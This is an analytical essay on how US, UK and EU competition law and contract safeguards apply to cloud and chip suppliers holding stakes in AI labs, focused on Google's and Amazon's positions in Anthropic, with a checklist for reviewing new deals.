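In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company to buy any part of another company's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, even if the buyer does not gain control. A plaintiff therefore has to define a market and show a likely harm, such as a supplier refusing to sell chips to a lab's rivals.

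The leading case about a supplier's stake involved du Pont, a chemical company that bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold it paint and fabric for cars. In 1946 and 1947, du Pont supplied about two-thirds of the paint and other finishes that General Motors used. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the holding broke the law, after finding that du Pont's shares had helped it win General Motors' orders. The case shows that a large minority stake in a customer can be illegal, and that the American government may challenge one decades later, whereas the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) would have had four months to act.

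Section 7 exempts stock bought "solely for investment", as long as the owner does not use it "by voting or otherwise" to reduce competition. Unlike du Pont's shares, Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares carry no votes, which makes the exemption easier to claim. It might still not apply, because "or otherwise" could cover pressure through a contract. A supplier that bought shares partly to secure chip orders might also struggle to show that it was only investing.

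The 2023 merger guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, describe three ways that a minority stake can harm competition. The owner may influence the other company, compete less hard against it, or learn its confidential plans. Google's stake in Anthropic raises the second concern even if Google has no influence over the company, because when Gemini takes Anthropic's customers, Google's shares in Anthropic lose value, which offsets part of the gain.

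Companies must usually notify the agencies before a large purchase of voting shares, but generally not before buying non-voting stock. Suppliers can therefore put billions of dollars into Anthropic without giving them the standard chance to examine the purchase first.

Section 8 of the same act forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies, regardless of who owns shares, with exceptions where the companies compete only a little. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for over three years, and left OpenAI's in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Whether this broke the law depends partly on whether the two companies were competitors then. No supplier's director sits on Anthropic's board, so section 8 currently has little relevance to Anthropic.

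### What the FTC's staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide information for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) described what the staff learned but anonymised most details, so readers can see that "at least one" partnership had a given term, but often not which one.

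All three partnerships gave the cloud companies significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, and required the labs to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. One cloud company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals. Internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another saw little risk in building computing capacity for a lab, since it could use or resell the capacity if the lab failed to pay.

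The control rights varied more between partnerships. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Some included exclusive terms. The staff also found that the partnerships did not rule out a cloud company later buying its partner outright.

One contract effectively prevented a lab from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. The FTC staff treated this as a commercial term, but it could also affect safety. A lab may want to release a risky model first on its own service, where it can watch how people use it. Under such a clause, it would have to release the model on the partner's cloud as well or delay the release. Anthropic does not seem to have had this restriction in July 2026, since Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's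 own services before it returned to the clouds.

The cloud companies also learned much more than a provider normally would by hosting a customer, so their access came partly from the partnership terms. At least one viewed its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some staff worked inside the partner company. One cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting AI's computing needs.

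The staff did not decide whether any of this was illegal or harmed competition, which they said would require evidence from other companies in the market. They described the risks only as areas to watch. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with the report in part and dissented in part. Holyoak joined the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) and also issued her own statement. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later, which made an immediate case based on the report less likely.

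### Khan's argument and the companies' replies

Lina Khan, who ordered the study, told an interviewer in February 2024 that she was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon required cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their investments, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan*. Her staff found required cloud spending in all three partnerships and exclusivity in some, but did not find that Amazon or Google had board seats.

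In the FTC's announcement of the report, Khan argued that these partnerships can lock labs in, deprive start-ups of key inputs such as computing, and expose sensitive information. In November 2026, Lichtenberg reported Khan's statement that the Anthropic stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts". Amazon and Google were still Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors, and the sums involved had grown much larger.

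Some of her claims are better supported than others. The worry about lock-in fitted OpenAI's early years well but has weakened, because OpenAI can now buy computing from anyone and Anthropic uses several clouds. Her claim about start-ups has weaker support. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods, but everyone was short of chips at the time. The claim about sensitive information has the strongest support, since the FTC's staff documented access to such information and Anthropic later warned its investors about it.

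The companies mainly pointed to what they do not control. Google said that Anthropic was free to use several clouds and that "we don’t demand exclusive tech rights", according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. Anthropic told the same outlet that its independence was a core attribute. Amazon said its investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", as quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. Microsoft called its Mistral stake a "fractional investment" in Neowin's *Microsoft's partnership with AI startup Mistral avoids probe by UK's CMA*.

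Amazon makes a good point that Anthropic might not have survived as a competitor to OpenAI and Google without suppliers' money. But a supplier that helps a lab enter the market can still face a conflict of interest later, and none of these replies addresses that conflict.

### The proposal that Google sell its AI stakes

The US Justice Department once proposed a stronger measure than any in the merger reviews. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and that November the department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that could compete with search, including Anthropic. The department did not have to show that Google had any influence over Anthropic, because the sale was a remedy for Google's conduct in search.

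Anthropic opposed the demand, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and Microsoft. In March the department withdrew the demand, saying it could have unintended consequences in the fast-changing AI industry, and asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments. Mehta's decision that September did not require Google to sell its Anthropic shares or Chrome.

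Forcing Google to sell its Anthropic stake would be much harder now, because at the listing the stake was worth far more than the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised from the public. Google's shares carry no general vote but gain votes when an outsider buys them, so a single buyer of the whole stake would have almost 8% of Anthropic's general vote. A remedy that helped competition could therefore give outside shareholders more say over the lab.

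### The purchases at Anthropic's listing

Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock in November 2026, and no regulator stopped them. No regulator is known to have opened a review of the purchases, although authorities often make early enquiries in private.

The four-month British period for the November purchases runs until about 20 March 2027. The CMA can also treat a series of purchases within two years as a single deal made on the date of the last one, so it can consider Google's latest $10 billion investment together with earlier purchases in that period. The other buyers face little regulatory risk because each of their purchases was for less than 1% of Anthropic.

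### Google and Anthropic under each test

The table applies each test to Google's stake in Anthropic as it stood after the listing. The answers are estimates based on published terms, except for the CMA's 2024 finding.

| Test | Evidence that matters most | Likely answer for Google |
|---|---|---|
| UK material influence | Whether Anthropic depends on Google's chips or money | The CMA found none in 2024; arguable now |
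| UK de facto control | Whether Google can determine Anthropic's policy | No |
| EU decisive influence | Vetoes over strategy, or extreme dependence on Google | Probably not |
| US advance notice of share purchases | Whether the shares have votes | Probably none required |
| US ban on harmful share purchases | Likely effect on competition, for example between Claude and Gemini | Unsettled |
| US exemption for investors | Whether Google bought only to invest, and how it uses the stake | Doubtful, because Google is also a supplier and competitor |
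| US ban on shared directors | One person on both boards | No shared director known |

The assessment of Google's influence over Anthropic changes most under the UK's material influence test. Since 2024, Anthropic has made a much larger compute commitment to Google, and Google has gained the right to defer part of its funding. Anthropic's UK turnover is also no longer likely to be too low for the case to qualify for UK merger review.

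Google's contract is only about 14% of Anthropic's total commitments. The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Mistral partly because Mistral bought most of its computing elsewhere. Google's share would rise to about 28% if officials also counted the chip rent that Anthropic owes Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs. Even then, Anthropic has other suppliers and a lot of cash, so the CMA could reasonably reach the same result as in 2024.

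Dependence might matter less under American law. A plaintiff could accept that Google has no influence over Anthropic and argue that Google's Anthropic shares weaken its incentive to compete through Gemini. The plaintiff would still need evidence that Google had reduced its effort or raised its prices, and Google's heavy spending on Gemini would be a strong defence.

### Passing a competition test and affecting safety

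These laws protect competition, and a supplier can affect a lab's safety decisions without reducing competition. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India under a licence, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 went through the government. Neither action gave the supplier more control over the lab, as merger law defines control.

The British investigation dealt with safety mostly in passing. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. The published decision does not assess the safety work separately, because the CMA was looking at commercial policy. A lab could have full control of its prices and products and still cut its safety testing to keep a supplier's funding.

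If Google threatened to defer funding unless Anthropic released a model a month before testing finished, the threat might help prove that Google had material influence. The CMA would also need to find that the deal harmed competition, and the early release would be evidence against that, since customers would get a new product sooner and Gemini would face a stronger rival. If Google instead pressed Anthropic to delay the model by a month, the CMA could more easily show harm to competition, even if the delay made the model safer.

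## Safeguards against supplier influence

Merger law protects competition, so a lab worried about supplier pressure on its safety decisions must rely on its own charter and contracts, or on new legislation. A supplier can influence a lab through votes, the board, contracts or confidential information, or by persuading others, such as officials. The table lists safeguards in order, from those a lab can adopt when it issues shares to one that only a legislature can impose.

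| Safeguard | Route it closes | Who uses it now |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting stock | Votes | Anthropic, for Amazon, Google and other partners |
| Cap on holdings | Votes, and the size of the financial interest | Anthropic, for Amazon and Google |
| Directors chosen by people with no financial interest | Board | Anthropic; OpenAI in part |
| Information barriers | Information | US regulators, as a condition of some mergers |
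| Recusal | Board | Many companies, for directors' personal interests |
| Several suppliers | Contracts | Anthropic; OpenAI since 2025 |
| Financing that allows for a safety pause | Contracts | No lab, as far as is known |
| Public disclosure | Persuasion, and contracts in part | Anthropic since October 2026 |
| Legal separation | Votes, board and information | Railways and banks in the past; no AI company |

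### Shares and board seats

A lab can limit suppliers to non-voting stock and still raise large sums from them, as Anthropic has done with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. But a large shareholder without votes also cannot hold the founders accountable. Investors don't seem to mind. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. However, companies that can insist on such a structure may have been better to begin with.

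Non-voting stock can also make a supplier harder to monitor. US rules that require large shareholders to report their stakes, and companies to disclose their dealings with them, generally cover only voting stock. Amazon could therefore face lighter reporting duties for its non-voting stock in Anthropic than a pension fund would for the same number of voting shares. A lab could fix this by promising to disclose its dealings with anyone who owns more than 5% of its stock, voting or not.

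Amazon could still block a change to the terms of Class N, Anthropic's non-voting stock, if it converted all its notes. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund. If the fund could vote them, Amazon would have about 55% of the class vote after conversion instead of 64%, which is still a majority.

A cap on holdings works only if it covers everything a supplier can obtain. Amazon's 12% cap leaves out its unconverted notes, and Amazon seems able to waive it. A stricter cap would count notes and warrants as shares and let only directors with no ties to the supplier waive it. Under a 15% cap of this kind, Amazon would have to sell about 1.27 billion of the 3.48 billion shares it could hold, worth $105 billion at the listing price. Amazon would probably never have lent Anthropic money on those terms. A cap can also backfire, because a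 supplier with fewer shares loses less when its demands hurt the lab.

The members of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its board, but they have left a seat empty for months. Delaware law would allow Anthropic's charter to let the trust's remaining directors cast the vote of any empty trust seat, so the trust would keep its majority while it looked for a replacement. At OpenAI, the foundation that appoints the directors has a large financial stake of its own, about a quarter of the company.

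### Information barriers, recusal and several suppliers

An information barrier limits which of a supplier's employees can see a customer's confidential information. When the aerospace company Northrop Grumman bought the rocket-motor maker Orbital ATK in 2018, the FTC required Northrop to keep rival missile makers' information away from its own missile business. Anthropic could ask Google for a similar barrier, so that engineers who help Claude run on Google's chips could not pass on what they learn to the team building Gemini.

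The barrier would slow that technical work, because the best advice on running a model often comes from people who have built one. It could also fail because the same chief executive oversees both teams, and Anthropic might not notice because it cannot see what Google's staff tell each other. An outside monitor with access to the supplier's records would help. The barrier should exempt security warnings, so that researchers like those at Amazon who found the weakness in Fable 5 could still report such problems.

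Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision. A lab could require any director who invests in, works for or does business with a supplier to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. This has little downside unless several directors have such ties, in which case the board may lose the people who understand the contracts best. Recusal does not remove the pressure on directors who have no personal ties but know that the lab cannot easily replace Google's chips. Recusal at the supplier might protect a lab more. If the Google managers responsible for Gemini had no part in deciding who gets scarce chips, Anthropic would have less reason to fear slow deliveries.

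Buying compute from several suppliers weakens each one's threat to withhold it, but only if the lab has enough spare capacity with the others to keep running its work. A lab that rents equal amounts from seven suppliers and uses 85% of the total could lose any one of them without cutting its service. If its yearly compute bill were $40 billion, the idle 15% would cost it $6 billion a year. Few labs will pay that much for independence when their customers are already short of capacity. Contracts with minimum payments raise the cost further. Nearly all the suppliers also depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC, for their chips.

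### A financing condition that allows for a pause

Anthropic's agreement with Google ties funding to revenue targets that Anthropic redacted, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a supplier has promised a lab $10 billion if the lab's revenue over the previous twelve months reaches $95 billion by the end of the year. The lab earned $20 billion last quarter and expects its quarterly revenue to grow by $2 billion each quarter. Its revenue for the year would be 22 + 24 + 26 + 28 = $100 billion, which meets the target.

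Now suppose tests reveal a dangerous ability and the lab holds its next model back for six months. Revenue stays at $20 billion for two quarters before growth resumes, so the total is 20 + 20 + 22 + 24 = $86 billion. The lab misses the target by $9 billion, and the supplier can cancel the funding. A rewritten condition could say:

> If the company withholds or withdraws a model because of a documented safety finding, the revenue deadline moves later by the same number of days, up to 180 days in any two years.

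Six months after the original deadline, the lab's revenue for the previous twelve months would be 22 + 24 + 26 + 28 = $100 billion, as planned. The cost of waiting for the money depends on the terms.

| Terms | What happens after the pause | Cost to the lab and its shareholders | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Supplier cancels; lab sells $10bn of shares to others at a 10% discount | about $1.1bn | none, apart from its part of the shareholders' loss |
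| Extended deadline | Supplier pays six months late; lab borrows $10bn at 9% until then | $0.45bn | loses the right to cancel |
| Extended deadline, with payment on the original date | Supplier pays before the lab meets the target | none | about $0.4bn in expected losses |

The last figure assumes a 10% chance that the lab's growth never recovers, in which case the supplier's new shares lose 40% of their value.

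With a fixed deadline, the supplier could also offer to overlook the missed target in return for a concession worth up to $1.1 billion to the lab, such as a larger chip order or an earlier release. The extension removes that bargaining power, but the lab still loses $14 billion of revenue by pausing.

A supplier would reasonably worry that a lab with weak sales might falsely claim a safety pause. The contract could require the lab to support any pause with a finding under its published safety framework and approval from directors whom neither the supplier nor the lab's managers chose. An outside evaluator could confirm the dates of the pause. The supplier should receive the dates but not the finding, because a supplier with its own models, such as Google, could learn from the finding what Anthropic's Claude can do. Drug licensing contracts often have a similar rule that extends development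 deadlines when a regulator halts a trial.

The 180-day limit would protect the supplier from an open-ended delay but leave the lab exposed in the most serious cases, where a fix takes longer.

Other supplier contracts would need their own versions. Amazon's offer of a further $15 billion to Anthropic expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", so a six-month pause in taking new chips would use up a fifth of that time. A compute commitment could let the lab move unused purchases to the end of the contract, leaving the supplier to find another customer in the meantime. Broadcom's lease would be the hardest to change, because the banks financing the chips expect rent whether or not Anthropic is training a model.

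A lab can most easily get such a clause when it has plenty of cash and least needs the protection. Anthropic was in that position after its listing. A lab that waits until it is short of money will probably have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

### Disclosure

Anthropic's listing made its supplier contracts public, but with important numbers missing. On 27 October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the company for further information. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* that she asked about the links between its investors, compute purchases and revenue, and asked it to explain spending commitments it could not cancel. She also asked how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing tie to the company. That figure would show how much demand for Claude depends on companies that profit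 when Anthropic grows.

A lab concerned that publishing its prices and targets would help competitors could instead publish how close it is to each target in broad bands, such as "more than 20% above". Investors would then know whether a pause might cause the lab to lose its funding, and rivals would learn little about its prices.

Disclosure is also the main safeguard against a supplier that seeks influence through government officials. In October 2026 Warren and another Democratic senator, Richard Blumenthal, asked the Trump administration for records of its contacts with technology companies over AI rules. 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* reports that their letter cited press reports about a draft rule from May, which would have required a 60-day government evaluation of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones. The administration made the scheme voluntary after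 executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If those reports are right, a supplier and two labs all opposed the draft, so barriers between them would not have changed the outcome.

Publishing every contact might discourage companies from warning officials about real dangers. Publishing after a delay of perhaps 90 days would reduce that problem, and it would still have settled most of the argument about what Amazon's chief executive told the government about Fable 5.

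### Should the law separate suppliers from labs?

Some US politicians think these conflicts are too serious to manage. In July 2024 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren, wrote that the largest technology companies were "entrenching themselves" in generative AI through partnerships, equity deals and cloud credits, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats urge FTC, DOJ to crack down* (2024). Warren and Wyden then wrote to Google and Microsoft about their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Warren's office (2025) announced the letters and noted regulators' warnings that such partnerships can act as "de facto mergers". The trade publication DCD reported that the senators asked how much the labs had paid for cloud services and whether Google or Microsoft planned to buy the labs.

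Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, went further in October 2026 with a framework called the National AI Charter Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. The framework would also ban shared executive boards, exclusive bundling deals and "cross-equity stakes", which would presumably include Amazon's shares in Anthropic. Asked at an event on 1 December whether Amazon would have to give up either its cloud or its AI systems, Jayapal said it would (Saxena, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 2026). Amazon is based in her district. The framework is not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

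The fullest case for separation is *How to Regulate the Cloud*, by Ramzanali (2025) of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group. It proposes that companies renting out computing and development tools should not also own AI models or the applications that depend on them. It draws on an academic paper by Lina Khan, who argues that separation removes conflicts of interest and is easy to administer. A regulator can check who owns a company far more easily than whether Google delivered chips to Anthropic as quickly as it could have. An information barrier is a weak substitute because compliance with it is also hard to check.

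Ramzanali also points to American railways, which Congress required in 1887 to charge reasonable prices and not to discriminate between customers. In 1906 Congress went further and separated railways from coal mining. A railway that owned mines had a reason to treat other mines' coal badly, much as Google has a reason to favor Gemini over Claude.

Ramzanali rejects the objection that forced sales would punish shareholders, because a company that sells its cloud business receives something of similar value. Some analysts think the businesses would be worth more separately. The argument is weaker for a rushed sale. Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares were worth about $308 billion at the listing, nearly four times the size of the public offering, so selling them quickly would push the price down for all shareholders.

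A strong argument against separation is that labs have needed suppliers' capital. Before Anthropic's listing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company had used $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cumulative free cash flow, the money left after a company pays its running costs and investments. Amazon and Google supplied much of Anthropic's early money, when few other investors would have put in as much. Without those investments, Anthropic might have had to sell itself outright to one of the two. The argument has weakened as Anthropic has grown. Suppliers provided only about 22% of the money it raised at its listing.

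Opponents also say that other investors may be less patient. A supplier earns money from the lab's compute purchases while it waits for its shares to pay off, so it can tolerate years of losses better than a fund that must report returns every quarter. Outsiders who bought Amazon's and Google's shares would together get about 14% of Anthropic's general vote, too little to outvote the founders. Investors' patience matters much more at a lab whose founders lack such control.

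Separation would also leave the contracts in place. An independent Amazon cloud business would have no rival model to protect, but it would still profit from selling Anthropic more compute than Anthropic needed. It would have even less reason than Amazon does now to avoid overselling, because it would own no Anthropic shares that could lose value.

Ramzanali's proposal exempts companies that use their data centres only for themselves, so Google could keep both Gemini and its data centres if it stopped renting computing to outsiders. Anthropic would then lose one of its largest suppliers. Google is unlikely to choose this, since its cloud business was already bringing in more than $40 billion a year in 2024. The proposal covers cloud providers but not chip designers such as Nvidia.

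In the same paper, Ramzanali recommends both separation and a milder neutrality rule, which would require cloud companies to give similar customers the same access, prices and quality of service. The rule would suit small start-ups, which are easy to compare with each other. It would help Anthropic less, because hardly any other customer has a $110 billion contract, and Amazon could defend almost any difference in treatment by citing the deal's size.

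Full separation looks hard to justify on safety grounds while there is so little evidence that suppliers have pressed labs to take risks. There is a better case for letting suppliers buy non-voting shares while a lab is private, then requiring them to reduce their stakes over several years after it lists. The lab would get the money when other investors are scarce, and the conflict of interest would shrink as the lab became able to raise money elsewhere. The supplier would still have influence through its contracts, so the lab would need a pause clause too.

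### A checklist for a new deal

Documents to get:

- The final prospectus, if the lab is listed. Anthropic filed its version on 19 November 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The October filing left the price and share counts blank.
- The contracts filed with it. Anthropic's 33 exhibits include the investors' rights agreement, the financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip lease, and the trust agreement.
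- The supplier's own quarterly reports, which sometimes give terms that the lab leaves out.
- For a private lab, its charter or articles of association, and any decision by a competition authority that has read its contracts.
- The lab's safety framework and the log of changes to it.

Figures to compute:

- The supplier's percentage of the shares today, and its percentage if all its notes and warrants became shares.
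- Its votes in an ordinary board election, and in any vote reserved for its own class of stock.
- Its yearly profit on sales to the lab, divided by 1% of the value of its stake. With a 30% profit margin, the answer is about 2 for Amazon and about 750 for Broadcom at Anthropic, counting only the shares Broadcom bought at the listing. A high number means that the supplier will act mainly as a seller.
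- The lab's share of compute that comes from the supplier, including chips that the supplier designs and others lease out.
- The money the supplier could withhold if the lab's revenue stayed flat for six months, and whether the lab could pay its bills for the next year without it.

Warning signs:

- The supplier can choose whether to enforce a missed target.
- The supplier can waive its own ownership cap.
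- A company that sells a rival model can end the lab's supply at short notice.
- A side letter gives the supplier extra rights, as one did for Google at Anthropic.
- Board seats meant for independent directors stay empty while the lab negotiates a large compute contract.
- The lab loosens a safety rule shortly before a conditional payment falls due. The timing alone proves little, but it is a good reason to ask which directors approved the change and what they knew about the payment.
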